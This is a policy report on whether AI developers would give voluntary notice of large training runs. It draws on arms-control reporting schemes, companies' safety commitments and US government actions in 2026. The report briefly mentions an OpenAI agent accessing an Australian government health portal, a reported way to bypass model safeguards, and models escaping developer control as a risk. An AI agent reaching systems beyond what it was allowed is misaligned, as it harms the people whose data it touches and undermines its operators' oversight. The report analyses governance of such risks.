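The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. It asks every UN member to report its imports and exports of small arms and of seven kinds of major weapons, such as tanks and warships. Reports are due to the UN Secretary-General by 31 May each year. A state with no trade to report can send a nil return, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

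The Secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), a separate and legally binding agreement, has counted reports under both schemes. The figures below date from August 2026, and the percentages are of the UN's 193 members.

| Year covered | Reports to the UN Register (voluntary) | Share of UN members | Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 34% | 80 |
| 2022 | 79 | 41% | 80 |
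| 2023 | 72 | 37% | 81 |
| 2024 | 76 | 39% | 78 |
| 2025 | 72 | 37% | 70 |

Other counts differ because late reports keep raising the totals. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded 74 submissions in 2023 and 65 in 2024, with each year's reports covering the previous year. Part of that fall was due to reports that arrived later.

Far more states have reported to the Register than still do. UNODA says 175 have reported at least once, so more than 100 of them sent nothing for 2025. Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* links the decline to a lack of nil returns (reports that a state had no transfers to declare). If that explains most of the decline, the Register mainly lost states that had little to report, which matters less than losing the large exporters.

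UNODA describes reporting by the largest exporters as relatively consistent, but some of them were late with their reports for 2024. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) identifies the 68 states that had reported to the Register by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline. The United States, Russia and France, three of the world's biggest arms exporters, were not among them. They may have reported since, but a notice that late is of little use to anyone who wanted to act on it.

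The Register has one built-in check, since every international sale involves two states and both can report it. If Germany reports selling 20 tanks and the buyer reports importing 12, at least one report is wrong or incomplete. But the check fails if either report is vague. Stohl and Bramlett found reports under the Arms Trade Treaty that named the buyers only as "multiple states", gave the suppliers as "various", or withheld quantities.

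No such check exists for weapons that a state makes for itself, and reporting them is still optional. Mensah and Holtom write in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* that every expert group appointed since 1994 has considered upgrading this part of the Register. The only change, in 2022, was a standard form that states can choose to fill in. This measure has barely grown in almost three decades, although supporters of voluntary measures expect them to start small and grow.

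Other voluntary measures did become stronger over time. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to notify each other voluntarily of major military activities. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm added measures that states could verify, and a 1990 agreement in Vienna included on-site inspections. Ioana Puscas recounts this history in a UN study of confidence-building measures for AI. Getting from Helsinki to Stockholm took 11 years, and AI developers may go through several generations of models in that time.

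### Extra reports to the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Voluntary Reporting Scheme adds to the reports that states already owe the agency. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), a state might volunteer information about trade in uranium ore concentrate, shipping routes or transfers too small for compulsory reporting. It can also report monthly or quarterly when its agreement requires only yearly reports. A participation rate would mean little, because one state may volunteer information that another must provide under its agreement.

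The agency checks these reports against evidence the state doesn't control, including inspection results, news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. Its analysts assess each country roughly once a year, and their database of public sources collects new material twice a day. A false voluntary report could therefore draw attention to an activity the agency might otherwise have missed.

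If a state stops volunteering information, the agency gets less detail or hears later, but the compulsory reports and inspections continue. The scheme is the best checked of the four partly because so little depends on it. In the United States, no compulsory reports or inspections back up voluntary notices of AI training runs.

### Features that go with high reporting

The table compares the schemes and adds the Arms Trade Treaty, where reporting is compulsory.

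| Scheme | Share reporting | Form for "nothing to report" | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological declarations | About 60% at their peak | Yes | Little |
| Hague Code annual declarations | About a third in 2005, over two-thirds a few years later | Yes, since 2004 | Strong for launches, weaker for missiles in storage |
| UN arms register | 37% for 2025 | Yes | The other state in each sale |
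| Nuclear agency's voluntary reports | Not comparable between states | Not needed | Inspections and public sources |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 64% for 2024, as of October 2025 | Yes | The other state in each sale |

Making reports easy seems to help. The Hague Code's reporting rate doubled shortly after it introduced a form for states with nothing to report. In 2021, the Arms Trade Treaty added a box to its reporting form that lets a state forward its report to the UN Register. Of the 50 states that published their 2024 treaty reports by October 2025, 36 had ticked the box, and Stohl and Bramlett think it has brought in states that seldom used the Register. A developer could likewise send one form to several recipients if the recipients agreed on how to count compute.

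But the reporting rate can rise without the recipient learning much more. Suppose a scheme has 100 member states, of which 20 own missiles. At first, 17 of the 20 report, along with 16 of the other 80, for a rate of 33%. Introducing a nil form then leads another 34 states without missiles to reply, which raises the rate to 67%. The recipient still has reports from the same 17 missile owners. For training runs, the most important rate is the share of developers with a large run that announce it, although confirmations from other developers that they have no large run would also help if the recipient could check them.

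Another common feature is that the sender benefits. Only members of the Hague Code get access to other members' notices, and neighbours that exchange launch notices are less likely to misread each other's tests. A developer that sends a confidential notice to a government gets no comparable benefit unless the government offers something in return, such as early help with security or testing.

Making reports compulsory has helped less than one might expect. Of the 113 states that owed a treaty report for 2024, 50 sent it on time and 72 had sent it by 5 October 2025. Stohl and Bramlett found that overall compliance fell from 87% for 2015 to 64% for 2024, but much of that fall is because states have had longer to submit the older reports. When Stohl and Bramlett count only reports that arrived by about the first autumn after they were due, the rate was 70% for 2015 and has mostly stayed between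 54% and 64% since 2017.

Most of the states that fail to report under the treaty probably aren't hiding anything. Of the 41 that didn't report for 2024, 26 are among the world's poorest countries or small island states, which may lack the staff to do so. A company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP can't claim that it lacks the staff. This suggests that developers should find reporting easier than many states do, and that a developer's failure to report would be more suspicious.

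Four voluntary schemes can't show which of these features causes high reporting. The Hague Code introduced its nil form and improved its website at around the same time, so either might explain the increase. States also choose which schemes to join, and those that join are probably more willing to report. The biological declarations have had a "nothing to declare" form since 1991, yet even in the best year 40% of members sent no declaration. The cases do show that a scheme can survive for decades although many members don't report.

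### AI companies' promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model parameters, and publicly report their models' abilities and limits, but they didn't promise to announce training runs.

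Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score what each of the 16 companies had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model parameters, the average was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

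A score of 52% doesn't mean that the companies broke half their promises. The study measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. A developer that guarded its parameters well but told nobody about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The commitments were also loosely worded. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, so a company that never built one had less to do.

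The first of these objections is weaker when the promise is to notify, because the recipient knows whether it has been notified, whereas outsiders may not know how a company protects its parameters. The low scores on security are still a reason for concern, because a training notice would include some of the same information. But the study covered public statements, and a company might tell a trusted government office things it would never publish.

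Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to publish a safety framework, explaining how they would handle severe risks, by the next summit in February 2025. This promise is easier to check because the frameworks are meant to be public. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty (60%) had published a framework, and the other eight can't cite confidentiality because they had promised to publish.

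Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score only 52%.

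The companies never promised to meet the standards that Stelling and colleagues chose, so a company whose framework scored 8% may still have kept its promise to publish one. A good framework also doesn't prove that the company follows it. Together, the two results suggest that a clear promise with a deadline gets most signatories to produce a document, but that the document can lack substance.

When a promise has no deadline, people can disagree about whether a company has kept it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, *Time* reported. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline, so each side could defend its reading. A promise to announce training runs would need both a compute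 threshold and a deadline to avoid the same dispute.

Since these studies, some of the promises have become enforceable legal duties in California and the EU. More companies may now publish better frameworks, but that would be weak evidence of how well they keep voluntary promises, because they could be responding to the law. The newest voluntary promises, to admit embedded evaluators and appoint outside auditors, date from September 2026 and are too recent to have a record.

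### A slow disclosure in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, accessed an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, that was 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

For comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report the incidents its law covers. OpenAI would have met that limit only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's coming 72-hour limit if it had learned of the access at any time in August. The comparison shows how slow the disclosure was, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because neither law necessarily covers an incident like this one in another country.

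Incident reports are only indirect evidence about training notices. A developer has to discover an incident, work out what happened and decide whom to tell, all while worrying about lawsuits. OpenAI could not have reported the access in July because it didn't yet know about it. But a developer knows about a training run of 10^26 FLOP months ahead and has already calculated the compute, so a training notice may be less delayed than in the Australian case.

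In another way, the case may make developers look too reliable. The Australian government ran the portal and might have found the access in its own records, which gave OpenAI a reason to report it first. An undeclared training run has no victim who could find it this way. If a developer takes weeks to report something the other party could discover alone, it may be even slower to report something nobody else would notice.

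One case also can't establish a rate. Outsiders learn only about the incidents that companies disclose or that someone else uncovers, so a company with several disclosed incidents may be more honest than one with none.

### States made the promises, but companies train the models

Someone might object that we can learn little about AI from the record of the four schemes, because arms-control schemes bind states, while companies carry out most of the largest training runs. A state has diplomats, lasting treaties and neighbours that may retaliate, whereas a company can change its chief executive, run short of money or be sold to owners who may not care about an old promise.

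But states have often reported on behalf of companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare past and planned activities at plants that handle certain chemicals, as set out in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Many of those plants belong to private firms, so governments must first collect the information from them. The American promise under the Hague Code also covers commercial rocket launches. A government could pass on companies' notices of training runs in the same way.

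In both examples, though, the government can compel the company to report. The chemical convention is binding, and a private firm needs a licence to launch a rocket from the United States. These precedents therefore support a system in which companies must notify their government and governments then notify each other, but they don't show that companies would report if both steps were voluntary.

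The arms register differs from a scheme for AI developers in its number of participants. A few absences may not matter much among 193 states, but only about six developers can carry out the largest training runs, so the absence of one could leave out a sixth of the activity or more. Companies also compete for the same customers and staff, and can benefit within weeks from learning a rival's release plans. Members of the arms register reveal less by reporting, because it covers sales that have already happened.

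Krawec thinks developers might also report voluntarily to persuade lawmakers that new rules are unnecessary, a motive that applies more to companies than to states. She rates an AI version of the nuclear agency's voluntary scheme as moderately feasible, because developers already publish documents about their models and a threat of legislation could encourage them to publish more. If she is right about the motive, developers should report less when that threat fades. A good record from 2026, when Congress was considering several bills, might therefore not predict how well they would report in a year when it was considering none.

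### A record that would settle the question

Testing whether developers keep giving voluntary notice under competition requires comparing their notices with an independent list of training runs. Released models provide part of that list, since each large model came from a training run. For each one, a recipient can check whether the developer announced the run and how many days before it began. This check requires only an estimate of the model's compute and a dated archive of notices, so it can be done without inspectors.

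The recipient should publish how many runs each developer announced, how many it was later found to have left out, and how much advance notice it typically gave. The recipient could wait a year before publishing these figures to protect release plans. It should also record how much each notice left blank, since a developer under pressure may keep sending notices but put less in them.

The record would have to cover difficult periods, especially the months after a rival released a much better model, after another company stopped sending notices, and after a bill to make notices compulsory failed. If developers still gave as much notice as before, and in as much detail, that would be good evidence that the practice can survive competition. If one company's withdrawal led others to withdraw, voluntary notification would look like the arms register, which many states tried and then abandoned.

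Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt for a long time. If six companies each make one or two of the largest runs a year, in line with Belfield's estimate, there would be 6 to 12 such runs a year, or at most 36 in three years. If the companies announced all 36, and each run had the same independent chance of going unannounced, that chance could still be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence, from 1 − 0.05^(1/36)). Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 runs without a miss, or 25 years at 12 runs a year and 50 years at six.

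A recipient that checked only released models would miss any run whose model stayed inside the company. To find those runs, it would need chip counts, cloud records or employees willing to talk, and the record of voluntary notice would be only as complete as that evidence.

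## A civilian regulator or a national security agency as recipient

The recipient of the notifications will know more about the leading developers' plans than the developers know about each other's. It could be a civilian body, such as CAISI, the European Commission's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services, or it could be a national security agency. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA already decides which models are "covered" and so qualify for the US government's review before release.

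No published US rule requires a civilian regulator or a national security agency to collect notices of training runs, so the best evidence of how either would behave is how US officials handled finished models in 2026.

### Five tests for a recipient

Suppose Company A sends its sample notice in February 2027. The recipient must be able to:

- keep the notice secret, since it would tell a thief where to find the model and a competitor when to expect it
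- understand it well enough to notice when the chips, days and FLOP don't fit together
- compare it with other evidence, such as the site's electricity use
- act on a discrepancy by asking questions, sending inspectors or imposing a penalty
- answer to someone who can find out whether it did all this fairly and correct its mistakes

How hard the notice is to keep secret depends on how much of it is sensitive. Belfield (2025) considers, item by item, which information the company could publish and which it should show only to a trusted body such as its home government.

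| Item | Why a company might keep it private | What Belfield suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals could work out the release date and change their own plans | Weigh this against the benefit to schools, job centres and others who need time to prepare |
| Compute | Rivals could estimate the model's cost and ability | Weigh this against better public forecasts of ability and energy use |
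| Training data | Rare data are an advantage, and copyright holders might sue | Weigh this against a better-informed public debate |
| Expected capability | Rivals learn how good the model should be | Weigh this against better preparation for its risks |
| Site and its owner | Hackers learn where to look | Give full details only to government if publishing them would raise the risk |
| Security measures | Attackers learn the weak points | Publish an assurance and give government the details |
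| Outside testers and their time | Little reason | Publish |

Belfield doesn't say how to resolve this trade-off for dates, compute, data and expected capability. These are mostly commercial secrets, and several lose much of their value once the model is on sale. A description of how the company guards its parameters, however, is useful to thieves for as long as the company uses those methods. The recipient could therefore keep the security details in an annex that few officials may open, and publish some of the rest after a delay. The location may not be worth hiding. Belfield expected the locations of the largest runs to become increasingly obvious as clusters grow to a gigawatt, and added that satellite data can often show a site's energy source, such as its own gas turbines.

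He also points out that a company can tell a government about its plans without raising competition law concerns. Private exchanges among selected rivals are legally riskier. This advantage applies to any government recipient, civilian or not.

An agency must do more than read a form to understand a notice. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They recommended that an agency regularly interview employees at the leading developers and place inspectors inside the companies, as happens at nuclear plants. They also recommended a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency from a description. They named the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency as candidates to conduct the interviews.

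### The case for a civilian body

A civilian regulator can publish its rules, so a developer knows before starting a run whether it meets the threshold for notification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 draft included a threshold and quarterly deadlines that anyone could read, and commenters could ask for changes. The European Commission has also published its method of counting compute. A developer that disagrees with the Commission's classification of its model can argue its case and then go to the EU's courts.

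Other governments can also copy published rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If governments agreed on a common form, Company A could send nearly the same notice to Washington, Brussels and Sacramento.

CAISI also has the advantage of an existing working relationship with most or all of the leading American developers. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026), adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of leading American developers at roughly five.

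Handling notices takes few staff, so the objection that civilian bodies are understaffed is weak if they only receive notices. Five developers that each make one or two very large runs a year would send five to ten notices. If two officials spent a month on each, ten notices would take 20 months of work, or fewer than two full-time jobs. Testing finished models takes far more people. A blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 would require an evaluation by CAISI before release but let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up.

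Finding staff who understand the notices may be harder than paying them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Regulators and companies recruit from the same small group. This helps regulators understand the notices, but it also gives officials reasons to stay on good terms with future employers. Khan sees a related danger in a body that constantly revises its own standards, because such a body is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it".

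California is the best example of a civilian recipient. Ziosi and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but lets government bodies check their claims. Officials still have to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and which incident reports to look at first. Ziosi and colleagues expect these early choices to shape the state's oversight for years.

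Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, is harsher in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It found "no systematic way to verify compliance" in the law and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two assessments are compatible, because a state can have the power to check a claim without having a regular process for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build up its ability to evaluate models and to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents.

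The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality if the Office of Emergency Services doesn't analyse them and share what it learns. The same could happen to training notices sent to that office.

From January 2027, the office must also publish yearly figures on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Similar figures for training runs would make the recipient more accountable, but removing names gives little protection when there are only five companies. The office would reveal almost nothing by reporting that it had received eight notices, typically 40 days before a run, but if it reported that one developer had postponed a run over a security problem, rivals could probably guess which one.

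Civilian bodies' greatest weakness is their limited access to secret evidence. Drug regulators and patent offices routinely protect commercial secrets, but CAISI would need classified intelligence to learn, for example, that foreign hackers had entered a data centre. Khan says the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form, and she suspects that getting intelligence to the people who evaluate models may prove much harder than collecting it.

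### The case for a security agency

The NSA has the cleared staff and secure networks that CAISI lacks, and it can compare a notice with intelligence about foreign governments and hackers. If a foreign intelligence service were preparing to break into Company A's data centre, the NSA might be the first to find out, and it would know from the notice which three weeks mattered most.

The NSA's intelligence would be less useful for checking whether an American company's notice is true. The agency collects foreign intelligence, and US law restricts its spying on people and companies in the United States. For a run in Texas, the most useful evidence would be electricity and cloud records, which a civilian regulator could demand if Congress gave it the power. The NSA is best placed to detect runs abroad by developers that would never send it a notice.

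Its record on secrecy is also imperfect, and its valuable secrets attract both spies and leakers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large store of the NSA's documents and gave them to journalists.

The main complaint about the NSA's role under the executive order is that developers can't see the criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it normally could on a federal standard. The agency can assess a model whether or not the developer joins the scheme, and it informs the developer only "as appropriate", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, said that developers can decline the program but not the label. If the criteria for training notices were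 also secret, a developer would have to report every run or guess which ones met them.

Developers may also worry about what the NSA would do with the information. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. It also belongs to the Defense Department, which in 2026 was in a legal fight with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By notifying the NSA of a training run, Anthropic would tell part of that department when its next model would be ready and what it could probably do. In the same article, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian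 think tank, feared that giving officials a say in who gets early access could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

None of this is evidence that the NSA has misused a company's information, but a developer can decline to volunteer a notice without proof of misuse. Foreign developers have even more reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray expects their home governments to have sovereignty and security concerns about developers submitting models to an American intelligence agency.

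| Test | Civilian body | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secrets | Used to commercial secrets, poorly equipped for classified ones | Well equipped, with some famous failures |
| Understand the notice | CAISI knows the main developers, but the field is small | Strong on hacking, which is also the focus of its role under the order |
| Compare it with other evidence | Whatever the law lets it demand | Foreign intelligence, less on American companies |
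| Act on it | Fines in the EU and California; CAISI has no such power | Can label a model but, under the order, cannot stop it |
| Answer to someone | Published rules, courts, public statistics | The president, and committees of Congress that often meet in secret |

### The models held back in 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, wherever they were. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a version with added safeguards for the public. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *License To Model*. It had no reliable way to check users'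 nationality in real time, as Free Press Journal reported, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June, less than three weeks later, and Anthropic then restored access. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described two weeks of work with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a vague term.

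The Commerce Department, the civilian department that contains CAISI, issued the directive with hidden reasons, no hearing and no published standard. This looks like the conduct that critics fear from a security agency. Commerce's export-control powers let it act in the name of national security without the openness that people expect of a civilian regulator. The episode also weakens the argument that only a security agency can act quickly.

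Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and it limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events, together with the suspension of Anthropic's models, amount to licensing without a law. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the limit because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

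That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since its models raised similar concerns about hacking. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders can't tell whether it was. It imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other.

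The White House has also reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the UK government's AI Security Institute does. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still didn't know in October whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent.

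If Washington applied the same order of priority to training notices, Britain might learn of a three-week run only after it had ended. Choosing a civilian recipient wouldn't prevent this, because a White House request can apply to CAISI's work as easily as to the NSA's. But if the rules were public, British officials would at least know how long they had to wait. US allies were among those still waiting to see what the framework required when officials finished it in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

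### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that a government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but she is concerned about whether the review follows rules or depends on officials' discretion. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The questions also apply to training notices, with small changes.

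| De Mooy's question | What outsiders know about the US review | What a rule on training notices would have to state |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A rough description from press reports | The FLOP threshold and how to count |
| How long can review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on extensions | How long the recipient has to ask questions, and whether training may begin meanwhile |
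| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | About 100 organisations have early access, with no published criteria | Which agencies and foreign governments may read the notice |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | No published appeal | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Very little | Yearly figures on notices, delays and disputes |

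The rough description in the table comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). People briefed at the White House said that a covered model was a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. A month later, sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

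The framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A recipient that used the same definition for training notices would not be notified of runs meant to produce open models, even though a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it. Open-source developers were largely absent from the White House preview of the framework, as Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. A small company planning its first run above a threshold would need access to the rules more than OpenAI does.

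De Mooy doesn't ask the government to reveal its tests. For decades, officials have published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. The NSA could do the same, so using a security agency wouldn't require hidden criteria. This would be easy for training notices, because a developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it.

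A civilian body can also fail her questions. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of advanced models. The outlet is minor, but De Mooy mentions the same reported instruction. If the report is accurate, CAISI can publish these assessments only with the White House's permission, which weakens one of the main arguments for making it a recipient. California's yearly report is safer because state law requires it.

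De Mooy therefore wants consequences for an agency that stops reporting. It would have to tell an inspector general or Congress, and keep a public log of waivers and extensions. If it kept failing to report, its powers would expire unless Congress renewed them. These safeguards would be as useful for the NSA as for CAISI.

### Whether the power to stop a model makes developers say less

Suppose a new model earns Company A $50 million a day. A 19-day suspension would cost the company $950 million. If a frank forecast of the model's hacking ability raised the chance of suspension from 5% to 15%, it would cost the company $95 million on average. The company would get very little in return, so its lawyers would probably advise it to say less.

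A company notifying a recipient with the power to stop its model could hold back information more easily in some parts of the notice than in others. Officials can check the dates, the site and the number of chips against other evidence, and a false entry could bring a penalty. The model's expected capability is a forecast, which even an honest company can get wrong. Such a recipient should therefore expect fairly accurate facts about the computation and cautious, vague statements about what the model will be able to do.

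Withholding notice may not protect a developer, though. In June 2026 the government acted on what it had learned about a model already in public use, so Anthropic could not have avoided suspension by withholding a training notice. A developer that expects officials to find out anyway might prefer to tell them early rather than surprise them. OpenAI showed the government its plans and had 12 days of limited release, while Anthropic's models were unavailable to everyone for longer. But Anthropic had also let the US government test an early version of Mythos in April, and that didn't prevent the suspension. With only two cases, and Anthropic already in a dispute with the Pentagon, nobody can say whether openness helped.

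Comparing developers' forecasts with later test results would provide better evidence. If forecasts became vaguer after the summer of 2026, or more often turned out too low, the suspension probably made developers less frank.

OpenAI's blueprint avoids the problem by giving CAISI no power to block a release. Khan points out that liability for severe harm would then have to push developers to comply with the other duties, and that the blueprint covers liability in a single principle. A recipient without any power might get franker notices but be unable to act on them. One compromise would be to let officials stop a model because of test results but never because of the developer's own forecast, so that developers would have less to lose by forecasting frankly.

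### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposal keeps the power to stop a model but limits who can use that power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on reporting by Politico in October 2026, describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

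Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

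Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its concern to a judge in June and persuade the judge that Fable met the standard. It might have succeeded. The draft would also deny the NSA and the Pentagon any power to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it lost access to its two best models four months earlier and is still at odds with the Pentagon, though the rule would protect its competitors too.

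The high standard would let developers be frank in training notices, because there is no model to test before a run starts and a forecast alone could hardly prove an imminent risk. However, officials with serious but incomplete evidence would have to wait. Going to a judge is also slower than sending a letter with a 90-minute deadline, which matters if a model is already spreading beyond its developer's control.

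Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws, including California's. Khan's warning about OpenAI's blueprint also applies here. If Congress removes the state rules before the federal body has working methods, nobody will be doing the job in the meantime. Summaries of the draft don't mention notice of planned runs, so Commerce would learn of one only if an evaluator came across it and reported it.

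### A civilian recipient with a security agency behind it

The two kinds of agency could share the work. Company A would send its notice to CAISI, which would check the arithmetic and ask questions. CAISI would pass only the site, the dates and the number of chips to the NSA, leaving out the training data and the forecast of what the model could do. The NSA would reply that it had contrary evidence, that it had looked and found none, or that it couldn't tell. If it had such evidence, CAISI would ask for electricity records or send an inspector. Any penalty would rest on what the inspector found, so the company could see and challenge the evidence while the NSA protected its sources.

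The company could also publish a shortened notice and file the full one with CAISI. Khan suggests this for safety reports, so that a regulator can check whether a company is claiming trade secrets as an excuse to leave out awkward facts.

Executive Order 14409 does nearly the opposite. The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting other officials. The signed order added the Commerce Secretary to those officials, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A civilian department is therefore consulted, but an intelligence agency controls both the criteria and the decision.

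CAISI would have to be careful with reassuring replies from the NSA. Suppose that one notice in ten is false, that the NSA finds contrary evidence for 20% of false notices about American sites, and that it never wrongly accuses an honest developer. If it finds nothing, the chance that the notice is false is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 8%

If a notice about a site in the United States passes the check, the chance that it is false falls only from 10% to 8%. For a site abroad, where the NSA might catch 70% of false notices, the chance would fall to about 3%. CAISI would therefore still need meters, records and inspectors for runs in the United States.

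The design also requires the NSA to use the notices only for protection and verification, and an inspector general to confirm that it does. Outsiders would find these limits hard to check. Foreign developers would probably still refuse to let their notices reach the NSA. They could instead notify a civilian body at home, which would use its own country's intelligence service in the same way. The civilian bodies could then exchange what their rules allowed.

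A developer would also have to know who was in charge. Wasil, Smith and colleagues asked for a clearer division of duties among US agencies in 2024, and the number of possible recipients has since grown. Gizmodo reported in October 2026 that President Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his administration's work on "super intelligence". Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) described Clayton's task force as shaping the government's relationship with developers. The article, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, covered a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation for companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. A notice with that information would be more useful and more sensitive, so more agencies would want to read it.

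Congress would have to give CAISI the power to demand records and send inspectors. Voluntary notification could start sooner, because CAISI could add a page about planned training runs to the agreements it has with five developers. After June 2026, those developers would probably want a written promise that CAISI would not share the page with the export-control officials in its own department.

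## Developers' safety teams and industry bodies as recipients

A developer can start giving notice without waiting for a government agency. The engineers planning a training run could tell their own company's safety team, the safety teams of rival companies, or an industry body. The best-known such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. People in all three groups train or test large models, so they would understand a notice quickly. But they have much less power than a regulator to act if a notice is false or never arrives.

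### Notice inside a company

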